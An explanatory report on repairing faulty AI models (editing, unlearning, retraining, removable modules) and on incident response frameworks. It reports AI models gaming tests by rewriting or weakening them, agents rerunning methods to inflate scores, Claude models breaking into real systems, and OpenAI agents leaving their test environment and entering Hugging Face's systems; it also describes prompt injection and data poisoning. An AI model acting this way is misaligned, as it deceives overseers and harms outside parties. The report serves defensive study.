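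Four features of the usual tests had inflated the scores.

- Testers used the same prompt for the edit and the test, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- They fed the model the correct answer's tokens as it went along, so an early mistake could not lead to others.
- They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.
- They gave partial credit for matching tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the whole answer was right.

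Cutting off the answers hid many errors, because edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it. One output included the claim that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". On Llama 3 8B, with realistic prompts, ROME succeeded in 78.3% of cases when testers cut off the answer and 55.6% when the model stopped by itself.

Repeated editing was far worse. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME and MEMIT succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases on each of three models, and the models scored at most 2.8% on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning kept between 23% and 53% of its edits but severely damaged unrelated knowledge. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, although no method Yang and colleagues tried in batches reached 30%. A developer who uses MEMIT should therefore keep an unedited copy of the weights and apply the full list of edits to it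 each time, instead of editing the edited model again.

### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. They then restored the original activations at one place in the network and measured how much of the probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single set of activations in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the two-step networks in the middle layers, so those networks seemed the natural place to edit.

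In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layers where tracing located the fact being edited. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing had located there.

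These numbers slightly overstate the case, because ROME scored above 96% in every layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

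Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so the two papers conflict less than their titles imply. The middle layers are a good place to edit on average, but tracing an individual fact does not help find a better one. Both papers used short factual prompts, and Hase and colleagues tested no model larger than GPT-J, so the result may not hold for behaviours such as flattery or for current models. Still, a responder who has located a fault should try edits in several places and keep the one that scores best on questions not used for the edit.

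### Training a model to forget

Unlearning suits a fault that consists of material the model should not produce at all, such as a private address or instructions for making a weapon. Exact removal means retraining whatever learned from the data, which is affordable only if the developer built the model with that in mind. Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further, with one loss that pushes forgetting and another that protects everything else:

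$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \ell(x, \theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x \in D_r} \ell(x, \theta).$$

Here $\ell(x, \theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$ is the ordinary training loss, $D_f$ contains the material to forget, and $D_r$ contains the material to keep. The minus sign in $L$ reverses normal training on $D_f$, so lowering $L$ makes that text less probable. The number $\lambda$ sets the importance of keeping the material in $D_r$.

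The forgetting term has no limit. When the probability $p$ of a forbidden answer falls from 0.5 to 0.001, $\ell$ rises from 0.7 to 6.9, and at one in a million it reaches 13.8. Training can therefore keep lowering $L$ long after the answer has become too rare to matter, and may ruin the model's language in the process. One remedy is to stop early. Another is to minimise $-\log(1 - p)$ instead. This loss is only 0.001 when $p = 0.001$, so further training can barely reduce it. A developer can also train the model to give a substitute answer, such as a polite refusal.

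The protective term covers only what $D_r$ represents. Someone who wants a model to forget one fare rule should fill $D_r$ with questions about the neighbouring rules, because unlearning is most likely to damage the model's answers to those. A large sample of general text would contain hardly any such questions.

Ideally, a tester would compare the unlearned model with one trained from the start without $D_f$ and look for any difference. Developers seldom have that second model, so they instead ask about the forgotten material in several wordings and languages, test neighbouring knowledge, and run general benchmarks. A very low probability for the forgotten answer can itself be suspicious. A model that never saw a customer's address might occasionally guess the right street, so a model that avoids that street reveals what someone tried to remove.

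Suppressed knowledge can also return. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by rewording the questions and by briefly fine-tuning the model, sometimes on unrelated text. The usual explanation is that unlearning blocked the path from the knowledge to the output but left much of the knowledge in the weights. A good test of unlearning therefore includes an attempt to recover the material. If an unlearned model relearns it in 20 training steps, while a comparable model that never saw it needs 500, most of the knowledge was probably still there. Recovery is an especially serious problem for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model.

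### Repeating part of post-training

A developer can also correct a fault with ordinary training methods. The simplest is to train the model on examples of the right behaviour, as OpenAI's researchers did when they trained their misaligned copy of GPT-4o on secure code. New examples counteract the cause of the fault without removing it, so the fault may return if the reward signal still favours it.

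Changing the reward removes that pressure, but it also weakens any good habits the same signal taught. When the airline's supplier gave customers' ratings less weight, its model may well have become a little less friendly. Filtering the data removes bad examples before the model trains on them, but only those the filter can detect. The filter also has to be in place before training begins. GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin habit because its training started before the filter was in place.

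The most thorough of these corrections is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault and retrain from there with the new data or rewards. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and lost three days. The starting weights contain no trace of the fault, but the developer has to repeat all the training that followed the checkpoint, including the parts that went well, and the new run may differ in unrelated ways because of random variation.

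Corrections can work even when the cause stays unclear. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined from one production model to the next, and it hypothesises that updated training environments were responsible. If so, Anthropic reduced part of the problem without fully explaining it. But a developer who doesn't know which change helped can't be sure to keep it in the next version.

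### Ten failures and an automated researcher

Finding the right examples and rewards takes researchers' time, and AI agents have begun to do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that uses fine-tuning to remove failures such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

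It covered ten failures, including flattery, deception, privacy violations and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the target model's own output as training data.

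On each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

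For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced failures in almost all tests where another model invented scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns. But when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. A developer with a single set of failing questions should therefore collect differently constructed tests before training on a correction.

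The side-effect check could miss large losses. It tested each model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 tests of following instructions. It rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval on one of these lay below the original model's interval, which with so few questions takes a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods passed, but they all lowered the score for following instructions, five by between 9.5 and 12 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, because several failures used the same target model, but there was very probably a real loss. Anthropic's own summary of the study is therefore too generous in stating that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

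The comparison with people also needs care. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience of these failures, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

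But the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a result, whereas the agents could try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If random error has a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. That is small compared with the difference on deception, but it could matter where the scores were close. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They show that cheap, rapid trial and error can find good methods, not that the agents have better ideas. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference.

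An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960 plus the cost of the graphics processors. Somebody still has to check the agents' work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 methods became a reported result.

In a final experiment, closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training examples. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it brought the checkpoint to 65% on a test covering all ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72%. The gap may be larger in practice, because Sonnet 5 had optimised against this same kind of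 test.

All of this depends on having a test for the failure. Responders often don't have one on the first day of an incident, and building it may take them longer than the training.

### Whether a correction lasts

Developers train their models repeatedly, and deployers often fine-tune them too. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several open models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks. They tested 254 configurations, with editing methods that included MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, and in most configurations the edits became less successful. In one of the worse cases, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning with an adapter. In some other cases the rate hardly changed, and occasionally it rose. The outcome depended on the model, the editing method and the number of edits.

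AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues think this may be because AlphaEdit writes into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. This keeps side effects low, but it may also let later training overwrite the edits without increasing the training loss.

Fine-tuning can erase an edit without bringing back the old answer. In one example, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. A test that only checks for the old mistake would miss that the edit was lost.

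Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts learned in pretraining. In GPT-2 XL, the score for the pretrained facts stayed at about 80% through four kinds of later training, while most edited facts fared worse. Edits made with ROME were among the least durable after three of the four. They were the most durable after the fourth, which trained the model on other facts in the same format as the edits, so the similarity between old and new data seems to matter.

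The two studies disagree about whether freezing weights protects an edit, so developers can't rely on freezing for now. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers they had not edited, they lost more edits than when they trained all the layers. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang edited one or a few facts and froze most of the network, while Cheng and colleagues made hundreds or thousands of edits in other models.

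Neither study examined what happens to an edit when a new generation of the model is trained. Repairs made only in the released weights, including edits and unlearning, don't carry over to a version trained from an unedited base model. A developer can reuse a change to the rewards or the data in the next run, but it may fail there because other signals will have changed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

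The table compares the methods. "Not measured" means that none of the studies and cases described here provides a figure.

| Method | Time | Cost | Narrowness | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one fact (ROME) | Not measured | Not measured; no training run | Similar subjects still right: 75.4%, from 78.1% | Often lost in later fine-tuning |
| Many edits (MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Not measured | Not measured | Severe damage after 1,000 MEMIT edits in sequence | Varies widely; 93% to 50% in one case |
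| Approximate unlearning | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured; depends on the material to keep | Knowledge can return; rate not measured |
| New training examples | 30 minutes per attempt on small models; hours or days of search | At most $960 for five agents, plus graphics processors | Worse at following instructions in all ten cases | Not measured |
| Changed rewards or filtered data | At least one new training run | Not measured | Changing 30,000 preference pairs cost about 4 points in maths | Reusable in the next run; success there not measured |
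| Rerun from an earlier checkpoint | Three days lost in Anthropic's case | All training since the checkpoint | Not measured | Not measured |

Developers could fill in much of the last column easily. The airline's supplier already has 200 questions that once produced false promises. Asking each one ten times after every stage of training would show which stage brought the fault back. This takes 2,000 short answers per stage, which is far less computing than the training itself.

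## Models built so that one part can be removed

Editing and unlearning are difficult largely because ordinary training lets every example change every weight. A developer can prepare for removal by deciding before training which weights each kind of data may change. If some of the data later turns out to be bad, the developer can delete or retrain only the weights assigned to that data.

### SISA: separate models for separate data

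Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a simple version of this called SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated).

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, so that each example is in exactly one shard.
2. Each shard trains its own model, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
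4. To answer a question, all the models make a prediction and the majority wins.

To delete an example, the developer retrains one model without it, starting from the checkpoint saved before training on that example's slice. The other models were never trained on the example, so no trace of it remains.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion costs about 5% of full retraining, even without slices. Further deletions may fall in other shards. If the deletions are random, a given shard escapes all $K$ of them with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$, where $S$ is the number of shards. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

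$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K.$$

With 20 shards, 20 random deletions affect on average $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of the shards, and 60 deletions affect 95%. Slices help less than shards because they reduce the expected retraining for a single deletion by at most a third.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

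A responder's deletions are rarely random, so grouping related data can reduce retraining. If all the data from one supplier are in one shard, removing that supplier means retraining only one model. But a responder also chooses what to delete after seeing how the model behaves. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) reports that SISA's guarantee doesn't cover such requests and proposes a modified version that does.

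SISA is a poor fit for large language models. Twenty models that each read 5% of the text would be much weaker than one that read everything, and all 20 would have to run for every token. Researchers still work on the method, mostly for smaller problems. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to image classifiers.

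### Confining what a model learns to chosen weights

Gradient routing keeps a single model but controls which of its weights learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which is easier to write down. In its simplest form, one training step on an example $z$ changes the weight $\theta_j$ by

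$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ the training loss. The mask $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. Before training, the developer sets aside a small group of removable weights and labels as much of the data as possible.

| Training example | Removable weights | All other weights |
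|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Learn | Take part in the prediction but don't change |
| Labelled as wanted | Switched off | Learn |
| Not labelled | Learn | Learn |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The examples labelled as wanted have already trained the model to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model they had trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the two-step network. After the removal, the model predicted general articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it matched an ordinary model trained with 38% less. Part of this larger drop is unavoidable, because biology articles help a model learn those subjects.

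In a cruder experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the chosen weights raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. They then trained it for 32 steps on ordinary text and briefly on two virology texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its pre-deletion level on virology texts, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The removal had worked, but a responder would have needed that extra training before putting the model back into service.

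In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several removable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer, and the developer can switch the modules on and off in any combination. One model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

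### Modules trained by different organisations

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) takes the separation further, because different organisations can train its parts without sharing their data. Training starts from a model of 7 billion weights, already trained on public web text. Each data owner freezes a copy of this model and trains an additional module, called an expert, beside it. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well with one another. A router chooses which experts process each token. The operator can withdraw a dataset without retraining by removing its expert and the matching row of the router.

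Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, code and mathematics. The table shows scores with none of the experts and with all seven.

| Tasks | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Average of all 31 tasks | 42.4 | 52.4 |

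Leaving out only the news expert lowered the score for writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. The full model takes more compute to run because it uses 20 billion weights for each token instead of 7 billion.

The guarantee does not fully cover the best version, shown in the table. Its router was trained further on public documents that resembled the owners' private ones, and a classifier trained on the private data picked those documents. The rest of the router may therefore keep a faint trace of a dataset after its owner withdraws. Skipping this step makes removal cleaner and lowers the average score only slightly, to 51.3.

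### Adapters that a developer can detach

An adapter is the cheapest removable part, and deployers already use adapters widely. In the common LoRA design, a frozen weight matrix $W$ gets a trainable addition made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that an input $x$ produces

$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Deleting them restores the original model exactly. But it also removes everything useful the adapter learned, so a developer who wants to keep the good part of a training run needs at least two adapters and a way to divide the learning between them.

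Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried this on reward hacking. They had Qwen3-8B solve number puzzles in code and rewarded any solution that passed a test. The model also wrote out the test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with a trivial one, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor could recognise only the trivial tests.

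When Ward and colleagues penalised attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing trivial tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. Their own method, GRAFT, doesn't change the reward. Flagged attempts update only a removable adapter, while other attempts update both that adapter and a permanent one. The model also trains with the removable adapter switched off, on separate programming tasks that don't allow cheating.

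During training, the model with both adapters wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues detached the removable adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate on puzzles was still about 16 percentage points higher than before the training. This is encouraging for a responder because the researchers could remove a fault while keeping a skill that the model had learned in the same training run.

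### Whether the rest of the model learns it too

Deleting a part removes a behaviour only if the training method has kept the remaining weights from learning it too. Ward and colleagues tested this by training the same two adapters without routing, so that both learned from every attempt. After they detached one adapter, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

Missing labels make it harder to confine what a model learns to the removable part, because unlabelled examples can update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what the models had learned from stories about forests and trees. Filtering those stories out before training was the most robust method when all of them were labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the models worse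 at other stories.

The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories stores knowledge of forests in the removable weights. Those weights then help to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the remaining error is small and the other weights learn little from them. Results from a rival method, DEMix, support this explanation. DEMix also trained a separate module on labelled forest stories but did not use that module to predict unlabelled ones, and removal failed whenever any labels were missing.

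To measure how much leaks through, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

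As with unlearning, a tougher test is to try to bring the material back. The Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model's performance on biology, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after normal training needed only 50. Removing material with this kind of training seems to leave a model close to one that never learned it.

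But a model trained without certain data may still learn the same skills from other data. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a model with its module for stories about deadlines switched off predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. A model trained without any of those stories did slightly better, matching an ordinary model at 65%, so both had learned most of this ability from other stories. FlexOlmo's public model likewise scored 76.0 for writing news, although its developers had left news articles out of its training. Leaving out the news expert would settle a dispute over the articles' licence, but it wouldn't fix a fault in how the model writes news.

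Reward hacking may be easier to confine than knowledge, but the puzzle experiment doesn't show whether it is, because the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during GRAFT's training and there was little to remove. Better evidence comes from six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor did not detect "indeed". Routing only the flagged answers also suppressed the unflagged kind, although here Ward and colleagues also used a penalty when the removable adapter was off.

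Removing a part also doesn't change text that the model has already written. If OpenAI had used its Nerdy reward to train only an adapter, detaching the adapter might have stopped that model from mentioning goblins, but not a later model trained on answers it had already written.

### Who would pay for a removable part

The main objection to these designs is that they make every training run less efficient, although the developer may never need to remove anything. Besides the 5% penalty on general knowledge, a model trained with the strictest form of selective masking learns the removable subject poorly. Before the removal, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. Looser masks reduced this loss and still allowed a strong removal.

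Roland and colleagues reply that the alternative is often more expensive. A developer that wants to offer virology to approved laboratories, hacking skills to security companies and neither to the public would need a separately filtered model for each group. GRAM provides five such combinations in one run, with a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate models. This saves computing only for a developer that would otherwise train all five, which Roland and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

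For a single model, the extra computing is more like insurance against having to repeat the whole run. If a removable part adds 5% to the run's computing, it saves computing on average when the chance of a repeat would otherwise be above 5%. Most of the faults that developers have described publicly came from post-training, which takes much less computing to repeat, so those faults are a weaker reason to use modules in pretraining. But a developer can delete a part in minutes and restore it just as quickly if the deletion does harm, whereas the airline's customers waited 28 days for a corrected model.

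Anticipating the fault is the harder requirement, because nobody can label a fault they haven't thought of. It may be more practical to separate what the model learns by source, with one adapter for each reward signal. The airline's supplier could have given its new customer-ratings signal its own adapter and removed it in March. None of these studies tested this approach, and adapters trained together may come to depend on one another.

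No frontier developer is publicly known to use these designs in a released model. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, says it has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights. Ward and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion weights, but at that size they used only recorded examples, not reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

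## How organisations prepare for and run an incident response

Measures that stop or repair a fault, such as removing a part, are useful only if someone on duty knows when to use them and has the authority to do so. The airline in the invented example contained its false promises within a day because the employee who noticed them knew whom to tell, and that person could change the system prompt without waiting for permission.

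Security teams have long used a standard incident response cycle for break-ins and outages, and most guidance for AI adapts it. There is much more published guidance than public evidence that it works. Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The security cycle and what AI adds to it

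The cycle has four phases.

1. Preparation: the organisation lists its systems, decides who is in charge of an incident, sets up logs and practises.
2. Detection and analysis: responders confirm that something is wrong, judge how serious it is and look for the cause.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery: they limit the harm, remove the cause and restore the service. Eradication is the security term for correction.
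4. Post-incident activity: they work out what went wrong and change their plans.

In 2025 the US standards institute NIST reorganised its incident response guidance around six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition for Secure AI says these replaced the older four-phase cycle, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) attributes the four phases to the new guidance. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the first three functions together cover preparation and the coalition's own workflow still uses the four phases.

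Security teams usually grade an incident by its damage, such as stolen records or hours of downtime. That works badly for a model that has begun to misbehave but has not yet done much harm. A scale based on behaviour might look like this for the airline's assistant:

| Level | What the assistant does | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the wrong tone, such as flattery | Record it and repair it in the next release |
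| 2 | Makes false statements that cost customers money | Contain it the same day |
| 3 | Acts without permission, for instance by issuing refunds | Turn off the tool at once |
| 4 | Tries to get round a restriction or hide an action | Stop the system, then investigate |

An attempt to get round a restriction belongs at the top of the severity ranking even if it fails, because the same tendency may succeed against weaker defences. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the field has no standard classification for this triage, so one company may rate an incident as severe while another rates it as moderate.

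Responders save the checkpoint and prompts as evidence, but keeping a dangerous model's checkpoint is risky because another team could run it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model family involved to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

Someone must have the authority to stop a training run or an evaluation, including at night and without a meeting. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm that a pause would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when

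$$pH > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 processors that cost 2 dollars an hour each, so a two-hour pause wastes 200,000 dollars. If the harm at stake is 20 million dollars, the pause is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. An engineer who waits until they are fairly sure will wait far too long. But the engineer may have to justify the idle processors, while the harm may fall on another company. A written rule requiring a pause removes some of the pressure to keep the run going.

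Restoring a model takes more testing than restarting an ordinary service. The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to try to reproduce the original attack and to check the model's performance, robustness and fairness. It also recommends bringing the service back in stages, with closer monitoring and management approval at key points. The airline would rerun the 200 questions that had failed and the 1,000 that had not.

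### Three frameworks compared

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for how developers of the most capable models can respond to catastrophic risks that emerge only after release. Most of its measures, such as blocking a user or limiting requests, contain the risk without changing the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers can combine these measures, and that they need thresholds for using them and continuous logging.

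An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) applies the proposal to a hypothetical group that uses a model to attack essential services. The developer would first block the attackers' accounts. If it could not identify them, it might admit only users it had already vetted, limit how often they could send requests, and restrict the model's hacking abilities. These later measures would also affect innocent customers. None of the measures would work on copies of an open-weight model that other people run themselves.

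The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its 2025 framework for a wider audience, including companies that only use AI. The Japanese institute's concept, AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System), focuses on the emergency itself.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Preparation; monitoring and analysis; execution; recovery and follow-up | All four phases of the security cycle | Detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery |
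| Roles | Owners and decision-makers named in advance; contact with government and industry | Incident commander, AI engineers, lawyers and communications staff; separate duties for providers and customers | Addressed to senior managers, response teams and policymakers; coordination between companies |
| Containment options | Block users; limit requests; restrict features or uses; shut down the model | Filter inputs and outputs; reset memory; quarantine documents; disable tools; roll back | Isolate the faulty component; continue without it; return to an earlier model version |

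The coalition's containment advice is the most specific, because it varies with the type of system. A chatbot with memory may need its memory reset, while an agent may need its tools removed. One suggestion for simple chatbots is to lower the temperature, but this helps only if the faulty answer is an improbable one, and it could easily make the problem worse. The airline's March model version made false promises in answer to most of the refund questions, and at a lower temperature it would probably have made them more consistently.

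The coalition also provides a sample table of responsibilities. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and AI engineers carry out both decisions. The lawyers are accountable for what the company tells outsiders and for meeting legal deadlines. The table has no row for stopping a training run or an evaluation. The coalition expects organisations to adapt the table, and any company that trains models should add that row.

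AI-IRS evaluates a system's observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can see the system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data. Controllability is their ability to stop or change what it does. Operators need both, because they may be unable to stop a failure they can see, or may have to shut down far more than necessary when they can't tell which component is at fault. A company should assess both properties for each component separately. The airline, for example, can read and change its own system prompt but can't inspect or alter the weights of its supplier's model.

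The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates the benefits of AI-IRS with three invented incidents. In one, someone hides an instruction in the FAQ that a call-centre assistant consults, and the assistant tells callers that all returns are free. Without AI-IRS, the companies involved never find the cause, and the project returns to the trial stage. With AI-IRS, monitoring flags the edited FAQ and the assistant switches to a safe copy. The institute wrote both endings, so the example explains what AI-IRS is meant to do but is not evidence that it would work. The institute also says that the document is not a list of best practices.

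The coalition and the Japanese institute both started from NIST's guidance, so the similar stages in the three frameworks are not independent confirmation that the cycle suits AI.

### The playbook for poisoned training data

A playbook is a procedure an organisation writes in advance for one type of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI provides several sample playbooks in a format called CACAO, which lets software carry out some steps and assign others to people. One covers data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data to change a model's behaviour.

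1. The playbook starts with two settings, the location of the training data and an anomaly threshold of 0.85.
2. A script scans the dataset for suspicious labels and for changes in the distribution of the examples. Any example that scores above the threshold counts as anomalous.
3. A person reviews the scores, compares the results with known poisoning patterns and judges whether poisoning is likely. One such pattern is the signature of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.
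4. The playbook ends.

The playbook ends there whatever the reviewer concludes. It has no step for quarantining the data, pausing a training run that uses it or identifying the models already trained on it. The coalition labels this a detection playbook, and CACAO allows one playbook to start another, but this one doesn't. The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, goes much further. Depending on where the instructions came from, responders suspend the user's session, filter the retrieved documents or disable the agent. They then alert the security team and record the incident.

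The rest of the framework suggests how a developer could complete the poisoning playbook. If the reviewer confirms the problem, the developer should preserve a copy of the dataset and pause any run that uses it. The lineage record shows which model versions and reward models were trained on it. The developer can roll back any affected releases, remove the poisoned examples, retrain from a trusted checkpoint and test the result before restoring service.

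The manual review could easily take longer than the scan. Suppose that 250 of 400,000 examples are poisoned, and that the scan flags 80% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. The reviewer then receives 200 poisoned examples mixed with about 4,000 harmless ones. Checking all of these takes about 70 hours at a minute each, and the scan has still missed 50 poisoned examples. Some data would be even harder to catch. For instance, the number sequences that gave a student model a preference for cats might not look anomalous.

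### How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. A technical report by OpenAI describes what its staff noticed and decided.

| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
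| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders linked to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared internal service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
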